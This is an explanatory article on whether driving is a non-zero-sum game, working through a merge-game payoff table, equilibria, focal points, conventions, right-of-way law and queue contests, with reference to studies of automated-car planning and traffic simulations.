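# Is driving a non-zero-sum game? Game-theoretic models of yielding, merging and coordination on the road

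## What it means to call driving a zero-sum or a non-zero-sum game

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Drivers often face such decisions, as when one wants to join a motorway from a slip road just where another car is about to be, or when two cars reach an unsigned crossroads together. Each driver has to guess what the other will do before deciding how to act. Traffic researchers use game theory to describe how people handle these encounters, and engineers use it to write software for automated cars, which share the road with drivers they cannot talk to.

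A recurring question in this work is whether driving is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Some research on automated driving assumes it is not. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, built a planning program on the hypothesis that driving is not zero-sum and that people take some account of each other's goals. Song and Lin (2023), in *Non-zero-sum Game Control for Multi-vehicle Driving via Reinforcement Learning*, modelled cars at a crossroads without traffic lights as players in a non-zero-sum game. Calling driving non-zero-sum is a claim about payoffs rather than good manners, and a small example is enough to check it.

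### The parts of a game

In game theory, a game has players, actions and payoffs. The players are whoever makes the decisions, here two drivers. An action is something a player can choose to do, such as going ahead or yielding. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, with higher numbers being better. It doesn't have to include any concern for the other player.

A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of actions, one for each player, in which each action is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and the definition does not cover how players reach it.

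In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, as in a bet between friends, where the loser pays what the winner collects. In a constant-sum game, they add up to some other fixed total, as when two people divide ten euros. Subtracting five from each person's payoff makes that game zero-sum without changing anyone's choices, so the two kinds are strategically the same. In a non-zero-sum game, which many papers call general-sum, the players' combined payoff is higher in some outcomes than in others.

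### The merge game

A driver merging from a slip road may be on course to reach the same spot at the same moment as a through driver, who is already in the lane. Each driver can go (keep up speed and take the spot) or yield (slow down and leave it free). The table gives the payoffs in seconds of delay, with a minus sign because delay is a loss. In each cell, the first number is the merging driver's payoff and the second is the through driver's.

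| | Through driver goes | Through driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −2 |
| **Merging driver yields** | −2, 0 | −4, −4 |

If one driver goes and the other yields, the first loses no time and the second loses two seconds. If both yield, they slow down, hesitate and start again, and each loses four seconds. If both go, they crash. The figure of 100 seconds for a crash stands for a loss much larger than any delay. None of these numbers was measured, and most of the argument depends only on which losses are larger than others.

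The equilibria follow from the drivers' best responses. If the through driver goes, the merging driver loses 100 by going and 2 by yielding, so the merging driver should yield. If the through driver yields, the merging driver loses nothing by going and 4 by yielding, so the merging driver should go. The payoffs are symmetric, so each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does.

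If both drivers go, either could save 98 seconds by yielding instead, and if both yield, either could save 4 seconds by going, so neither cell is an equilibrium. If the merging driver goes and the through driver yields, the merging driver would fall from 0 to −4 by switching to yield, and the through driver would fall from −2 to −100 by switching to go. Neither gains by switching, so this cell is an equilibrium. The cell in which the merging driver yields and the through driver goes is an equilibrium for the same reason. Game theorists call these two equilibria pure because each driver settles on one action. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random.

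### A test for pure conflict

Adding up the payoffs is generally a poor way to test whether a game is zero-sum, because two people's payoffs need not share a unit. In the merge game the totals are clearly not constant, at −200 for the crash, −8 when both yield and −2 in each of the two equilibria. But suppose the merging driver is late for a flight and every second hurts ten times as much. Multiplying that driver's payoffs by ten changes the totals to −1100, −44, −20 and −2, yet both drivers' best responses stay the same. The April 2026 post *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* makes the same objection to loose talk of positive-sum games: anyone can rescale each participant's utility separately, so the sign of the sum has no meaning.

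A better test uses only preferences. In a game of pure conflict, technically called a strictly competitive game, whenever one player prefers outcome A to outcome B, the other prefers B to A. The full definition also covers players who choose at random, comparing their average payoffs. Suppose one driver's choice alone decides whether the two drivers lose 0 and 6 seconds, 2 and 2, or 6 and 0. The drivers disagree about which of any two outcomes is better, so the game passes the test as long as nobody chooses at random. But if the deciding driver tosses a coin between the first and last outcomes, each driver loses three seconds on average. Both would rather lose two, so the game is not strictly competitive under the full definition.

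Textbooks had long repeated that a strictly competitive game is a zero-sum game in other units. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), found no proof in the literature and supplied two. They showed that in any such game, one player's payoffs are the other's with the sign reversed, after multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) proves a more general version. A two-player game can therefore be rewritten as zero-sum if and only if it passes the preference test.

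The merge game is not zero-sum, because both drivers are better off when the merging driver goes and the through driver yields than when they crash. The merging driver gets 0 instead of −100, and the through driver gets −2 instead of −100. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change this. If we multiply the merging driver's payoffs by any positive number *a* and add any constant, avoiding the crash is still worth 100*a* to that driver. If we do the same to the through driver's payoffs with a positive number *c*, avoiding it is still worth 98*c*. Both drivers therefore gain, whereas in a zero-sum game one driver's gain would have to be the other's loss.

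The size of the crash figure hardly matters, since any value worse than −2 leads to the same conclusion. The game would be non-zero-sum even if crashes were impossible, because both drivers lose four seconds when both yield, and both do better if one of them goes.

Still, the zero-sum view of driving has some basis. The payoffs in each of the two equilibria add up to −2, so these outcomes are constant-sum, and adding one second to every payoff turns them into (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A driver who assumes that nobody will crash or dither, and thinks only about who gets through first, does face a zero-sum contest. But the same added second turns the crash into (−99, −99), so the zero-sum description fails once crashes are included.

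Song and Lin instead call a game zero-sum when the players try to move one shared function in opposite directions, and non-zero-sum when each player has an individual objective. This rule is convenient for writing software but too loose as a definition. In the ten-euro example, each person has an individual objective, yet their interests are directly opposed. The cars in Song and Lin's model are in a non-zero-sum game because each car's cost includes a penalty for coming too close to another, and the penalty applies to both cars.

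One can also apply the preference test to behaviour. Bansal and colleagues had 21 people use a keyboard to drive a simulated car, viewed from above. The participant's car and a software-driven car started in adjacent lanes, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended, 100 or 200 metres ahead. The software maximised a weighted sum of its own reward and the reward it ascribed to the human, and the researchers varied the weight. When the software counted only its own reward, the automated car failed to reach its lane in 6.7% of trials and the humans failed in 8.3%. When its own reward had 60% of the weight, the failure rates fell to 2.1% and 4.3%, and the humans who changed lanes successfully did so faster.

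Both sides did better under one way of driving than under another, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. The researchers attributed the automated car's improvement to better prediction, since the wholly selfish version planned as though the human were working towards the car's goal and had to keep revising its plans. The task also made shared gains easy to find, because two cars swapping lanes can both get what they want, unlike two cars competing for the same gap.

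### Three claims that people run together

People who call driving non-zero-sum may mean any of three things: that some outcomes are bad for both drivers, that several outcomes are acceptable to both, or that drivers can want different things without being enemies. Only the first makes a game non-zero-sum. The other two need separate arguments, because either can be false even if the first is true.

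Suppose a heavy lorry is in the through lane on an icy road, and braking hard would send it out of control, which would be worse for its driver than colliding with the merging car. The lorry driver will go whatever the merging driver does, so the merging driver's only sensible choice is to yield. Both drivers are better off with this outcome than with a collision, so the game is non-zero-sum. But it has only one equilibrium, so the drivers don't need to coordinate on who goes first.

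Choosing a side of the road is different again, because the drivers' interests don't conflict. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road without markings, and each can keep left or keep right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and lose nothing, but otherwise they meet head-on. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and neither driver has any reason to prefer one over the other. In the classroom exercise in *Discussing the game theory of walking/driving in class* (2015), volunteers picked a side, walked towards each other, and very quickly arrived at one of these equilibria. The exercise was only a demonstration for students, but its result fits a game in which players only need to make the same choice.

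This game and the merge game are both coordination games, which have several equilibria and in which the players do better by settling on the same one. In the merge game, a crash or a double yield is bad for both drivers and each can accept either order of passing, but they also disagree, because the merging driver prefers one order and the through driver prefers the other. With these payoffs, the disagreement is about a difference of two seconds, while the shared interest in not crashing is worth at least 98.

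The idea that people in conflict can also share interests is apparently harder to grasp than it looks. In the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that a prominent political theorist had praised the book warmly. Schelling tried to guess which of its ideas had impressed him, but it was none of them in particular. As the essay *“Zero Sum,” Framing Games, and Pareto* retells the story, the theorist had never before grasped that a conflict could be non-zero-sum.

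The merge game is what game theorists call a game of chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race at each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each player prefers that the other yield, and the worst outcome is that neither does. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) used a version that unfolds over successive moments to model two vehicles at an unsigned intersection, and treated a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car as the same problem. They also note that driving differs from most uses of game theory in economics because the vehicle has to pick one of several equilibria in real time, with no history of earlier play to go on.

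The merge game differs from chicken in one respect. A driver who swerves in chicken is better off if the other swerves too, because the result is a draw, but a driver who yields at a merge is worse off if the other also yields, because they then have to sort out who moves. Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, showed that such a difference changes the character of a game. If each player ranks the four outcomes of a two-player, two-action game from best to worst, there are 78 distinct games. Twelve are symmetric, and in eight of those the players agree on the best outcome. Rapoport sorted the remaining four by what happens when one player alone moves away from the cautious outcome, the one that results when both guard against their worst case.

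At a merge, the cautious outcome is that both drivers yield, since going risks a loss of 100 seconds and yielding risks only 4. If one driver then goes, that driver gains 4 seconds and the other gains 2. Rapoport calls a player who helps both but helps themselves more a "leader". In the textbook game of chicken, the player who stops swerving gains at the other's expense, and Rapoport calls that player an "exploiter". So when two drivers are waiting for each other, the one who goes does the other a favour, if a self-interested one, but this reasoning does not apply when the other car is already moving.

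### When one driver visibly moves first

The table assumes that the drivers choose at the same moment, each without seeing the other's choice. On a real road, one driver often acts first and the other sees it. A leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, describes that case. The follower observes the leader's action and makes the best response to it, and the leader chooses with that response in mind.

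Suppose the merging driver is the leader. If the merging driver goes, the through driver yields, because yielding loses 2 and going loses 100. If the merging driver yields, the through driver goes. The merging driver is therefore choosing between 0 and −2, and goes. If the through driver is the leader, the same reasoning ends with the merging driver yielding. Whoever moves first gets their preferred equilibrium, which here saves them two seconds.

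In a zero-sum game, a player never gains by revealing their move before the opponent chooses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, doing so lets the opponent pick the winning response. A driver who edges forward early, however, wants the other driver to see it.

All this relies on the two drivers agreeing about who leads. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) examines what happens when they do not. In its example, one car comes up behind a parked fire truck and has to move into the next lane, where a second car is driving alongside. The first car can change lanes ahead of the second or behind it, and the second can carry on or yield. If both drivers think they are leading, the first cuts in while the second carries on. If both think they are following, the first waits to move in behind while the second slows down to let it in ahead.

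Geary and colleagues simulated all four combinations with cars that replanned every 0.4 seconds and started up to 1.5 car lengths apart. They recorded how long both cars took to finish and counted a failure as ten seconds. The cars took 4.87 seconds on average when they agreed that the first would go behind, and 6.25 seconds when they agreed that it would go ahead. When both tried to lead, the average was 9.89 seconds and they almost never finished safely. When both tried to follow, the average was 10.0 seconds because every attempt failed.

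The researchers assigned these beliefs to the cars, so the figures measure the effect of a mismatch but not how often one happens. They do support the merge game's structure of two workable outcomes and two bad ones. Cutting in ahead took longer on average, and if the second car had started in front, it could end in a collision even when both cars agreed on it. The two orders of passing are therefore not always equally good, even though both are equilibria and the table shows them as symmetric.

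### What the payoffs leave out

Drivers care about more than delay, and some of their other concerns can change which game they are playing. Comfort is fairly easy to add to a model. Song and Lin penalize each car for the square of its acceleration and of its steering angle, so braking twice as hard quadruples that part of the penalty. Their formula also covers staying on the intended path, keeping to the desired speed and keeping clear of other cars, but it has no term for the law, pride or the wishes of anyone on board.

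The law can remove the disagreement. Suppose the merging driver has a legal duty to give way, and the prospect of a fine or of taking the blame makes going as bad for that driver as losing an extra three seconds. The merging driver now gets −3 by going while the other yields, which is still better than the −4 from both yielding, so both equilibria survive. But the merging driver does better by yielding to a car that goes, at −2, so both drivers favour the same order. If the legal penalty is equivalent to more than four seconds, the merging driver yields whatever the other driver does, which leaves a single equilibrium. A priority rule with modest penalties can thus turn chicken into a game with an agreed best outcome, provided that drivers know the rule and take the penalties into account.

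Pride has the opposite effect, because it makes yielding more unpleasant. In the merge game, a driver would prefer crashing to giving way only if they valued saving face at more than 98 seconds, as the original daredevils perhaps did. Even two drivers that proud would not be in a zero-sum game, since each would still be better off going while the other gave way than if both gave way.

When a car carries passengers, it is no longer obvious whose payoffs count. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a rider might like a car that yields readily to others, but want it to behave differently when pressed for time. Another driver cannot tell which behaviour the rider wants that day. The same paper includes a small example of how easily a modeller can misjudge someone's payoffs. The researchers' planning program gave the human driver the same reward as the car, which favoured the fastest possible lane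 change. Participants were generally slower than the car. The researchers' explanation is that they had told participants to change lanes safely and naturally before the road ended, but had not told them to hurry.

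## How drivers can settle on one of several acceptable plans

Both drivers in the merge game can accept either order of passing, but knowing this does not help them choose one. Each should go if the other yields and yield if the other goes, so each has to predict what the other will do, while the other is making the same kind of prediction. Whichever driver they both expect to go first should do so, and the other should yield.

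Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, poses the same problem, which game theorists call equilibrium selection, for two drivers approaching a crossroads. Each driver's best choice depends on what they believe the other will do. Suppose the merging driver thinks the through driver will go with probability *p*. Going then loses the merging driver 100*p* seconds on average. Yielding loses 2 seconds if the through driver goes and 4 if not, which averages 4 − 2*p*. Going is better only if 100*p* is less than 4 − 2*p*, so *p* must be below 4/102, or about 3.9%. The merging driver should therefore be about 96% sure that the other will yield before going ahead.

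### Leaving it to chance

The same figure gives the game's third equilibrium, a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose their actions at random and independently of each other. If each driver goes with probability 4/102, the other loses the same amount on average by going as by yielding, and so has no reason to change.

The mixed equilibrium works poorly. Both drivers yield 92% of the time, exactly one goes 7.5% of the time, and they crash about once in 650 encounters. Each loses 3.92 seconds on average, while even the driver who gives way in a pure equilibrium loses only 2. Making crashes worse does not help, because the drivers just yield more often. If a crash meant a loss of 1,000 seconds for each driver, each would go 0.4% of the time and lose 3.99 seconds on average.

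McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, follows Sugden in noting that a mixed equilibrium can also describe a population in which some people always take the aggressive action and the rest never do, so no individual has to choose at random. In the merge game, about 4 drivers in 102 would always go. If more drivers started going, yielding would become the better choice and some would learn to yield, while if fewer did, going would become the better choice. A population can get stuck at this mix as long as drivers have no way to tell their two roles apart.

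### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that people often coordinate by finding an option that stands out to both of them, which he called a focal point. He tried puzzles on an informal sample of people who could not confer. When asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time, a majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

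Heads is no better an answer than tails, but people expect others to pick it. They seem to reason about this rather than say the first thing that comes to mind. McAdams cites an experiment in which 35.2% of people who were free to name any flower said "rose", compared with 66.7% of those who earned more by matching a partner's answer.

Schelling thought that a focal point should be conspicuous and unique. Most people went to the house when a map had one house and many crossroads, but to the crossroads when it had one crossroads and many houses. What counts as conspicuous depends on who is looking. His respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, and he suspected that this helped explain why Grand Central was popular. On the road, the car clearly in front might be the obvious one to go first, but two drivers viewing the scene from different angles may not find the same thing obvious.

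Merging is also harder than naming a side of a coin, because the drivers want different things. Schelling tested this by paying one player $3 and the other $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 players who stood to gain more from it, and by 15 of the 22 who stood to gain more from tails. Most of the second group gave in, presumably because holding out would probably have earned them nothing. Still, answers paired at random match only 58% of the time, compared with about 75% in the version without a conflict.

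Later experiments have been less encouraging. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, report that conspicuous labels help greatly when players don't mind which equilibrium they reach, but help less when each player prefers a different one. In some experiments with such conflicting preferences, people matched less often than they would have by choosing at random. This may be because players hold out for their favourite equilibrium, or because they dislike earning less than the other person. To separate these explanations, the researchers designed a game in which one player always earned more than the other, but neither cared which equilibrium they reached. People still used the labels despite the inequality, so the main obstacle was the conflict over which equilibrium to choose.

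In those laboratory games, participants earned nothing whenever they failed to coordinate. Drivers have a much stronger reason to yield, because they crash if neither does. Since this applies to both drivers, they are more likely to fail by both yielding than by both going ahead.

### Conventions

People who face the same problem repeatedly can also rely on what happened last time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the philosopher David Lewis drew on Schelling's work in a 1969 book that analysed conventions as arbitrary solutions to recurring coordination problems. A convention sustains itself because nobody has a reason to depart from it while others follow it.

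Lewis's definition has five conditions. Everyone follows the regularity, everyone expects the others to follow it, and people have roughly the same preferences about combinations of actions. Each person wants everyone to follow it, provided all the others, or all but one, do. Finally, there is an alternative regularity that people would want everyone to follow if the others were already following it. These facts must also be common knowledge, which means everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. McAdams thinks something weaker is enough in practice, since nobody reasons through infinitely many steps.

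Driving on the left or the right is the standard example. Sugden (2005), in *Spontaneous Order*, doubts that people keep to the required side because the law tells them to. British drivers often break the laws on seat belts, working windscreen wipers and sounding the horn at night, yet they almost always keep left. They may get away with ignoring the seat-belt law, but driving on the right would put them in the path of oncoming traffic whether or not the police were watching.

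Priority at a merge is a less obvious case because the drivers disagree about who should go first. Sugden argues that people can have conventions even in the textbook game of chicken. Chicken fails Lewis's condition that everyone wants the others to conform, since a player who swerves would rather the other swerved too. The merge game meets that condition. If the custom is that the through driver goes first, the merging driver loses out but, having yielded, still wants the through driver to go, because a second yield would delay them both by four seconds. A priority custom can therefore hold up better in the merge game than in chicken.

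Lewis's account explains why a convention lasts, but a driver also needs to know which convention applies here and whether this particular stranger follows it. Critics such as the philosopher Margaret Gilbert object that Lewis requires nearly everyone to conform, whereas real conventions often survive widespread neglect. His strict requirement makes sense on the road, because a driver who overestimates how many people give way may have an accident, while a similar mistake about how many people send thank-you notes does little harm.

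### Who arrived first

A custom for merging has to give the two drivers different instructions, so they need some way to tell their roles apart. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied a similar problem in animals contesting a territory. If each animal is prepared to fight as the owner but backs down as the intruder, the two avoid a fight. This works even when the difference between them is arbitrary, meaning that ownership does not change the payoffs by making an animal stronger or the territory more valuable to it.

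Drivers can also use who arrived first, or who is coming from the right, to settle on a plan. For example, they can follow the rule "go if first, yield if second". If everyone does this, nobody gains by doing anything else, so the rule is an equilibrium. The opposite rule, under which the later arrival goes first, would also be an equilibrium.

McAdams uses Sugden's analysis to show how such a rule could develop from the mixed equilibrium. Suppose drivers who arrive first happen to go slightly more than 3.9% of the time. Drivers who arrive second are then better off always yielding, which makes going more attractive to those who arrive first, until they always go. In McAdams's version of chicken, one encounter in nine ends in a fight before the players notice the difference between their roles, and none does once the rule is established. In the merge game, the rule would reduce the average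 loss for a driver who arrives first half the time from 3.92 seconds to 1 second.

People may extend a familiar rule to new situations. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) discusses Sugden's example of a narrow bridge, where the driver closer to it goes first, much as people serve whoever is first in a queue.

The rule's weakness is that it can be unclear who arrived first. McAdams notes that if both sides of a property dispute sincerely believe they are the owner, a convention of respecting ownership leads them into a fight. The same can happen to two drivers who each think they were first. If I believe I was first and expect the other driver to follow the rule, they will go only if they believe they were first too. Going is my best response only if the chance of that is below 3.9%, or about one in 25. If drivers could usually brake in time, so that going together meant losing 20 seconds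 instead of 100, I could tolerate an 18% chance that we disagreed.

### A signal that both drivers can see

A traffic light removes that ambiguity. Suppose a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each is equally likely to get green. If both obey, a driver loses nothing on green and 2 seconds on red, so the average loss is 1 second.

Neither driver gains by disobeying the signal, because obeying always puts them in one of the two pure equilibria. The economist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium, in which players base their actions on a random signal and none of them would want to act differently after seeing their part of it. Unlike in the mixed equilibrium, the drivers don't choose independently, and they never both go or both yield.

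No signal could do better for both drivers, since their losses add up to at least 2 seconds in every cell of the table. The light is also fairer than a fixed order, because the same driver does not always have to wait. Arrival order can serve the same purpose without a light, as long as both drivers perceive it the same way and each arrives first about equally often.

However, obeying a signal is only one of the equilibria it creates. If everyone went on red and stopped on green, no driver would gain by switching alone. McAdams raises this point about mediators, in response to the game theorist Roger Myerson's observation that neither player could gain by ignoring a mediator's advice if the other was expected to follow it. McAdams asks where that expectation comes from, and answers that the advice makes one outcome focal. A traffic light likewise depends on a convention about what the colours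 mean, and most merges and narrow streets have no light.

### Letting the payoffs decide

The payoffs sometimes single out one equilibrium. In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten described two ways this could happen. One is payoff dominance, in which every player does better in one equilibrium than in any other. The merge game has no payoff-dominant equilibrium, because each driver prefers to go first. But if the merging driver faces a legal penalty worth three seconds for going, as in the earlier example, both drivers do better when the merging driver yields, so that order is payoff dominant.

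Risk dominance is a criterion for choosing the safer equilibrium when players are unsure what the other will do. In a two-player, two-action game, we calculate for each equilibrium how much each player would lose by being the only one to deviate, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the original merge game, the losses are 4 and 98 in both equilibria, so both products are 392 and the criterion does not favour either driver.

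Now suppose the through driver loses one more second by yielding, perhaps because a loaded van takes longer to get back up to speed. This driver now loses 3 seconds instead of 2 when yielding alone, and 5 instead of 4 when both drivers yield. Everything else stays the same.

| Equilibrium | Merging driver's loss from deviating | Through driver's loss from deviating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging driver goes, through driver yields | 4 | 97 | 388 |
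| Merging driver yields, through driver goes | 98 | 5 | 490 |

The second product is larger, so risk dominance favours the through driver going first. The merging driver should go only if the chance that the other will go is below 3.9%, as before, but the through driver's limit is now 5/102, or 4.9%. If both are equally unsure of each other, going therefore becomes worthwhile for the through driver first. The earlier objection about rescaling does not apply to this comparison, because multiplying all of one driver's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten.

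Payoff dominance and risk dominance can select different equilibria. Isoni and colleagues cite an experiment by López-Pérez and others in which a player who chose the safe action earned 90 points whatever the other player did. A player who chose the risky action earned 110 if the other player did the same, but nothing if the other player chose the safe action. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium where both earn 110, and risk dominance selects the one where both earn 90. Only 16% of the games ended at the better equilibrium, and 35% ended at the safer one. Players evidently cared about risk, but in about half the games their actions still didn't match.

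Drivers also can't see everything that other drivers stand to lose. They may notice that a van is loaded, but not that its driver will miss a flight if delayed. A one-second difference in delay is much too small for two strangers to notice and act on, so risk dominance is more likely to matter on a real road when the difference is large or obvious.

### How a custom can emerge by trial and error

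Over many encounters, small differences in payoffs can matter even if nobody is aware of them. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled a coordination game that different people play again and again. Each player learns about only some of the earlier games and chooses the best reply to what people did in them, but occasionally makes a mistake. Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, people will typically play one particular equilibrium almost all the time over the long run, even without common knowledge or much rationality.

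In two-player, two-action games where deviating alone from either of two equilibria would make a player worse off, the favoured equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, according to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008). In the merge game with the loaded van, suppose each driver bases their choice on 100 past encounters. If the through driver customarily goes first, five merging drivers must go by mistake before yielding becomes a through driver's best reply. If the merging driver customarily goes first, only four through drivers must go by mistake before yielding becomes a merging driver's best reply. (Mistaken yields could also upset either custom, but it would take more than 95.) Because mistakes are rare, five are much less likely than four, so the custom that favours the through driver lasts longer.

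Young defines a convention as the equilibrium that everyone expects in a situation with more than one. He observes that without a convention, two drivers who met on a road would have to get out and negotiate which side to take. *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention* describes a simulation in which programmed drivers on a circular road could settle on a shared side of the road on their own.

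However, *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a finding by the economist Glenn Ellison that random mistakes can take a very long time to move a population from one equilibrium to another, although later work found shorter times when the population can move through a series of similar states. It also cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman that the model can select any stable outcome, given suitable assumptions about how likely each mistake is. This matters for driving because people are probably more likely to yield by mistake than to go by mistake. Young's model is therefore better evidence that customs can arise without a planner than it is of which custom will arise.

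### What the law adds

A government can help drivers settle on one plan faster by announcing a rule. The usual explanation is that people obey the law because it punishes those who don't, which changes their payoffs. McAdams argues that the law can also work as a focal point, by changing what people expect of each other without changing their payoffs.

McAdams imagines a state that orders everyone to drive on the left but is known never to enforce its orders. If drivers have no other way to choose a side, the announcement gives each of them a reason to expect others to keep left, which makes it in their own interest to do the same. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) studied this idea with a laboratory game of chicken.

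The theory also covers cases in which drivers disagree. McAdams borrows Schelling's example of a bystander who steps into a jammed junction and starts directing traffic. The bystander has no power to punish anyone, and drivers need not think the order is fair. But a driver who sees the bystander wave another car on expects that car to move, and so has a reason to wait. The white line down the middle of a road works similarly. Each driver might like more than half the width, but the line shows where oncoming drivers will probably be. But drivers would ignore a line that left one side too narrow for a car.

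Anyone can create a focal point, but people are more likely to have heard of a law than of a private suggestion, and a law stands out from competing advice. McAdams thinks penalties are still necessary because some people benefit unusually much from breaking a rule, and drivers who take risks do not bear all the losses from an accident. An unenforced announcement would also be unlikely to make drivers switch to the left if everyone already kept right.

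McAdams also cautions that when a failure to coordinate would be very harmful, a focal point may not reassure people enough to abandon a safe but inefficient choice. In the merge game, the safe choice is to yield. A give-way sign can easily get the merging driver to wait, because waiting is better if there is even a 4% chance that the through driver will go. But the through driver should keep going only if the chance that the merging driver will ignore the sign is below 3.9%. If that chance is higher, the through driver may slow down too, and both lose four seconds.

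### Where right-of-way rules run out

Rules that depend on arrival order fail when two cars arrive at the same time, or nearly so. Giving priority to the car on the right settles most ties between two cars on crossing roads. But if four cars reach a crossroads at once, one from each direction, every driver has a car on the right and should wait. The rule also doesn't settle who goes first when two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, because neither is on the other's right.

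A rule can also make priority depend on something drivers have to judge for themselves. Living Economics' *Right Priority* describes a Belgian rule under which cars from the right had priority but lost it if the driver hesitated before entering the junction. Drivers could easily disagree about what counted as hesitation. Drivers on the left also had a reason to look as though they would not stop, because they could gain priority by frightening the other driver into hesitating. The article argues that this turned a coordination problem into a game of chicken and caused many accidents.

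Two drivers who think alike can get stuck on a narrow street. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, consider two automated cars that meet in a narrow corridor with one waiting bay. Either car can pull in while the other passes, but they block each other if they commit to incompatible plans. If they run the same software and the situation looks the same to both, they make the same choice, when one needs to wait and the other to go. The researchers cite reports of automated cars from the same company getting stuck together at narrow junctions and in car parks. They point out that programming a priority rule into the cars is not enough, because the rule fails whenever the other driver does not follow it.

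Local practice can also differ from the written rule. Gulati, reviewing McAdams's work on law and coordination, notes that similar stop and yield signs work better in some parts of the world than in others. In Gulati's hometown in India, most drivers did not seem to understand a stop sign. A visitor who relied on the sign would wrongly expect cars to stop. The visitor's best response is to drive as local drivers expect, whatever the law says, but nobody has written those expectations down.

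## Where drivers' interests still conflict

A shared expectation about who goes first can keep two drivers from crashing or both waiting, but one of them still has to go second. Much everyday driving looks like an effort to avoid going second, as when people race to the end of a closing lane, weave through heavy traffic or push in front of anyone who looks likely to brake. If such contests decide most of what drivers gain and lose, calling driving non-zero-sum is correct but not very informative.

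### Queues

Suppose a narrow stretch of road lets one car through every 2 seconds, and two cars are waiting to enter it. The first gets through after 2 seconds and the second after 4. The waits add up to 6 seconds whichever car goes first, so deciding the order is, by itself, a constant-sum game.

A driver who joins the back of a ten-car queue gets through after 22 seconds. Cutting in at the front reduces this to 2 seconds but makes each of the other ten drivers wait 2 seconds longer. The queue-jumper's 20-second gain therefore equals the others' combined loss.

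These totals stay fixed only while cars keep getting through at the same rate. If the two drivers spend 3 seconds edging forward and braking before either enters, they get through after 5 and 7 seconds. Even the driver who goes first would have got through sooner, after 4 seconds, by giving way at once. Avoiding the contest therefore benefits both drivers and everyone queuing behind them.

Drivers may still have a reason to contest a place briefly, but not to keep it up. If the contest lasts 1 second, the drivers get through after 3 and 5 seconds, so a driver who is sure of winning should contest the place, because yielding at once means getting through after 4 seconds. A driver with an even chance of winning waits an average of 3 seconds plus the length of the contest, which is worse than yielding if the contest lasts more than a second.

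Now suppose one driver is late, and each second of waiting costs that driver 30 cents but costs the other only 10. The total cost is 100 cents if the late driver goes first and 140 if the other does. Letting the late driver go first therefore lowers the total cost, but the other driver loses 2 seconds and gets nothing in return. Each driver still prefers to go first, so the choice of order is still a pure conflict.

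Both drivers can benefit from the difference in urgency if they can trade. If the late driver pays the other 40 cents to go first, both end up 20 cents better off than if the less hurried driver had gone first. They can also benefit without money by taking turns. If they meet twice and each is late once, always letting the late driver through costs each of them 100 cents in total, compared with an average of 120 if they toss a coin each time.

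Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, imagines in *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code* (2020) that people could declare an urgent trip in a database shared by fleets of automated cars. Other cars would make way for them, and they would have to make way for others later. Templeton adds that the cars should not slow down people who get nothing back, and that letting people pay for priority could give the rich better rights on the road.

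### When pushing ahead slows everyone down

The queue-jumper in the example gains time at other drivers' expense without slowing the queue as a whole. In dense traffic, pushing ahead can also reduce the number of cars that get through. This may create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each driver does better by pushing ahead whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse when all push ahead than when nobody does.

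Jun Tanimoto and colleagues at Kyushu University have looked for prisoner's dilemmas in simulated traffic. They started with a road that narrows from two lanes to one. Cooperators always kept to the lane that continued, while defectors used whichever lane was emptier and cut in later. *Dilemma game structure hidden in traffic flow at a bottleneck* (Nakata, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2010) followed up a 2009 study by the group and again reported prisoner's dilemmas with many players, but only in certain traffic conditions. According to the group's later summary, the dilemma appears when traffic is dense but still moving, not when the road is clear or jammed.

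The later paper, *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues, 2014), examined whether lane changes could cause the same problem without a bottleneck. It simulated a two-lane ring road with a cellular automaton, which divides the road into cells and moves the cars in discrete time steps. The simulated cars are slow to start after a stop and sometimes brake at random. Cooperators never changed lanes, and defectors changed lanes to get ahead.

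The researchers treated each group's average speed as its payoff and the flow of traffic as the payoff to society. They varied the share of cooperators at several densities. A density of 0.1 means that roughly one cell in ten holds a car.

| Density | Who drives faster | When traffic flows best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Little difference | Little difference |
| 0.141 and 0.179 | Lane changers | Everyone changes lanes |
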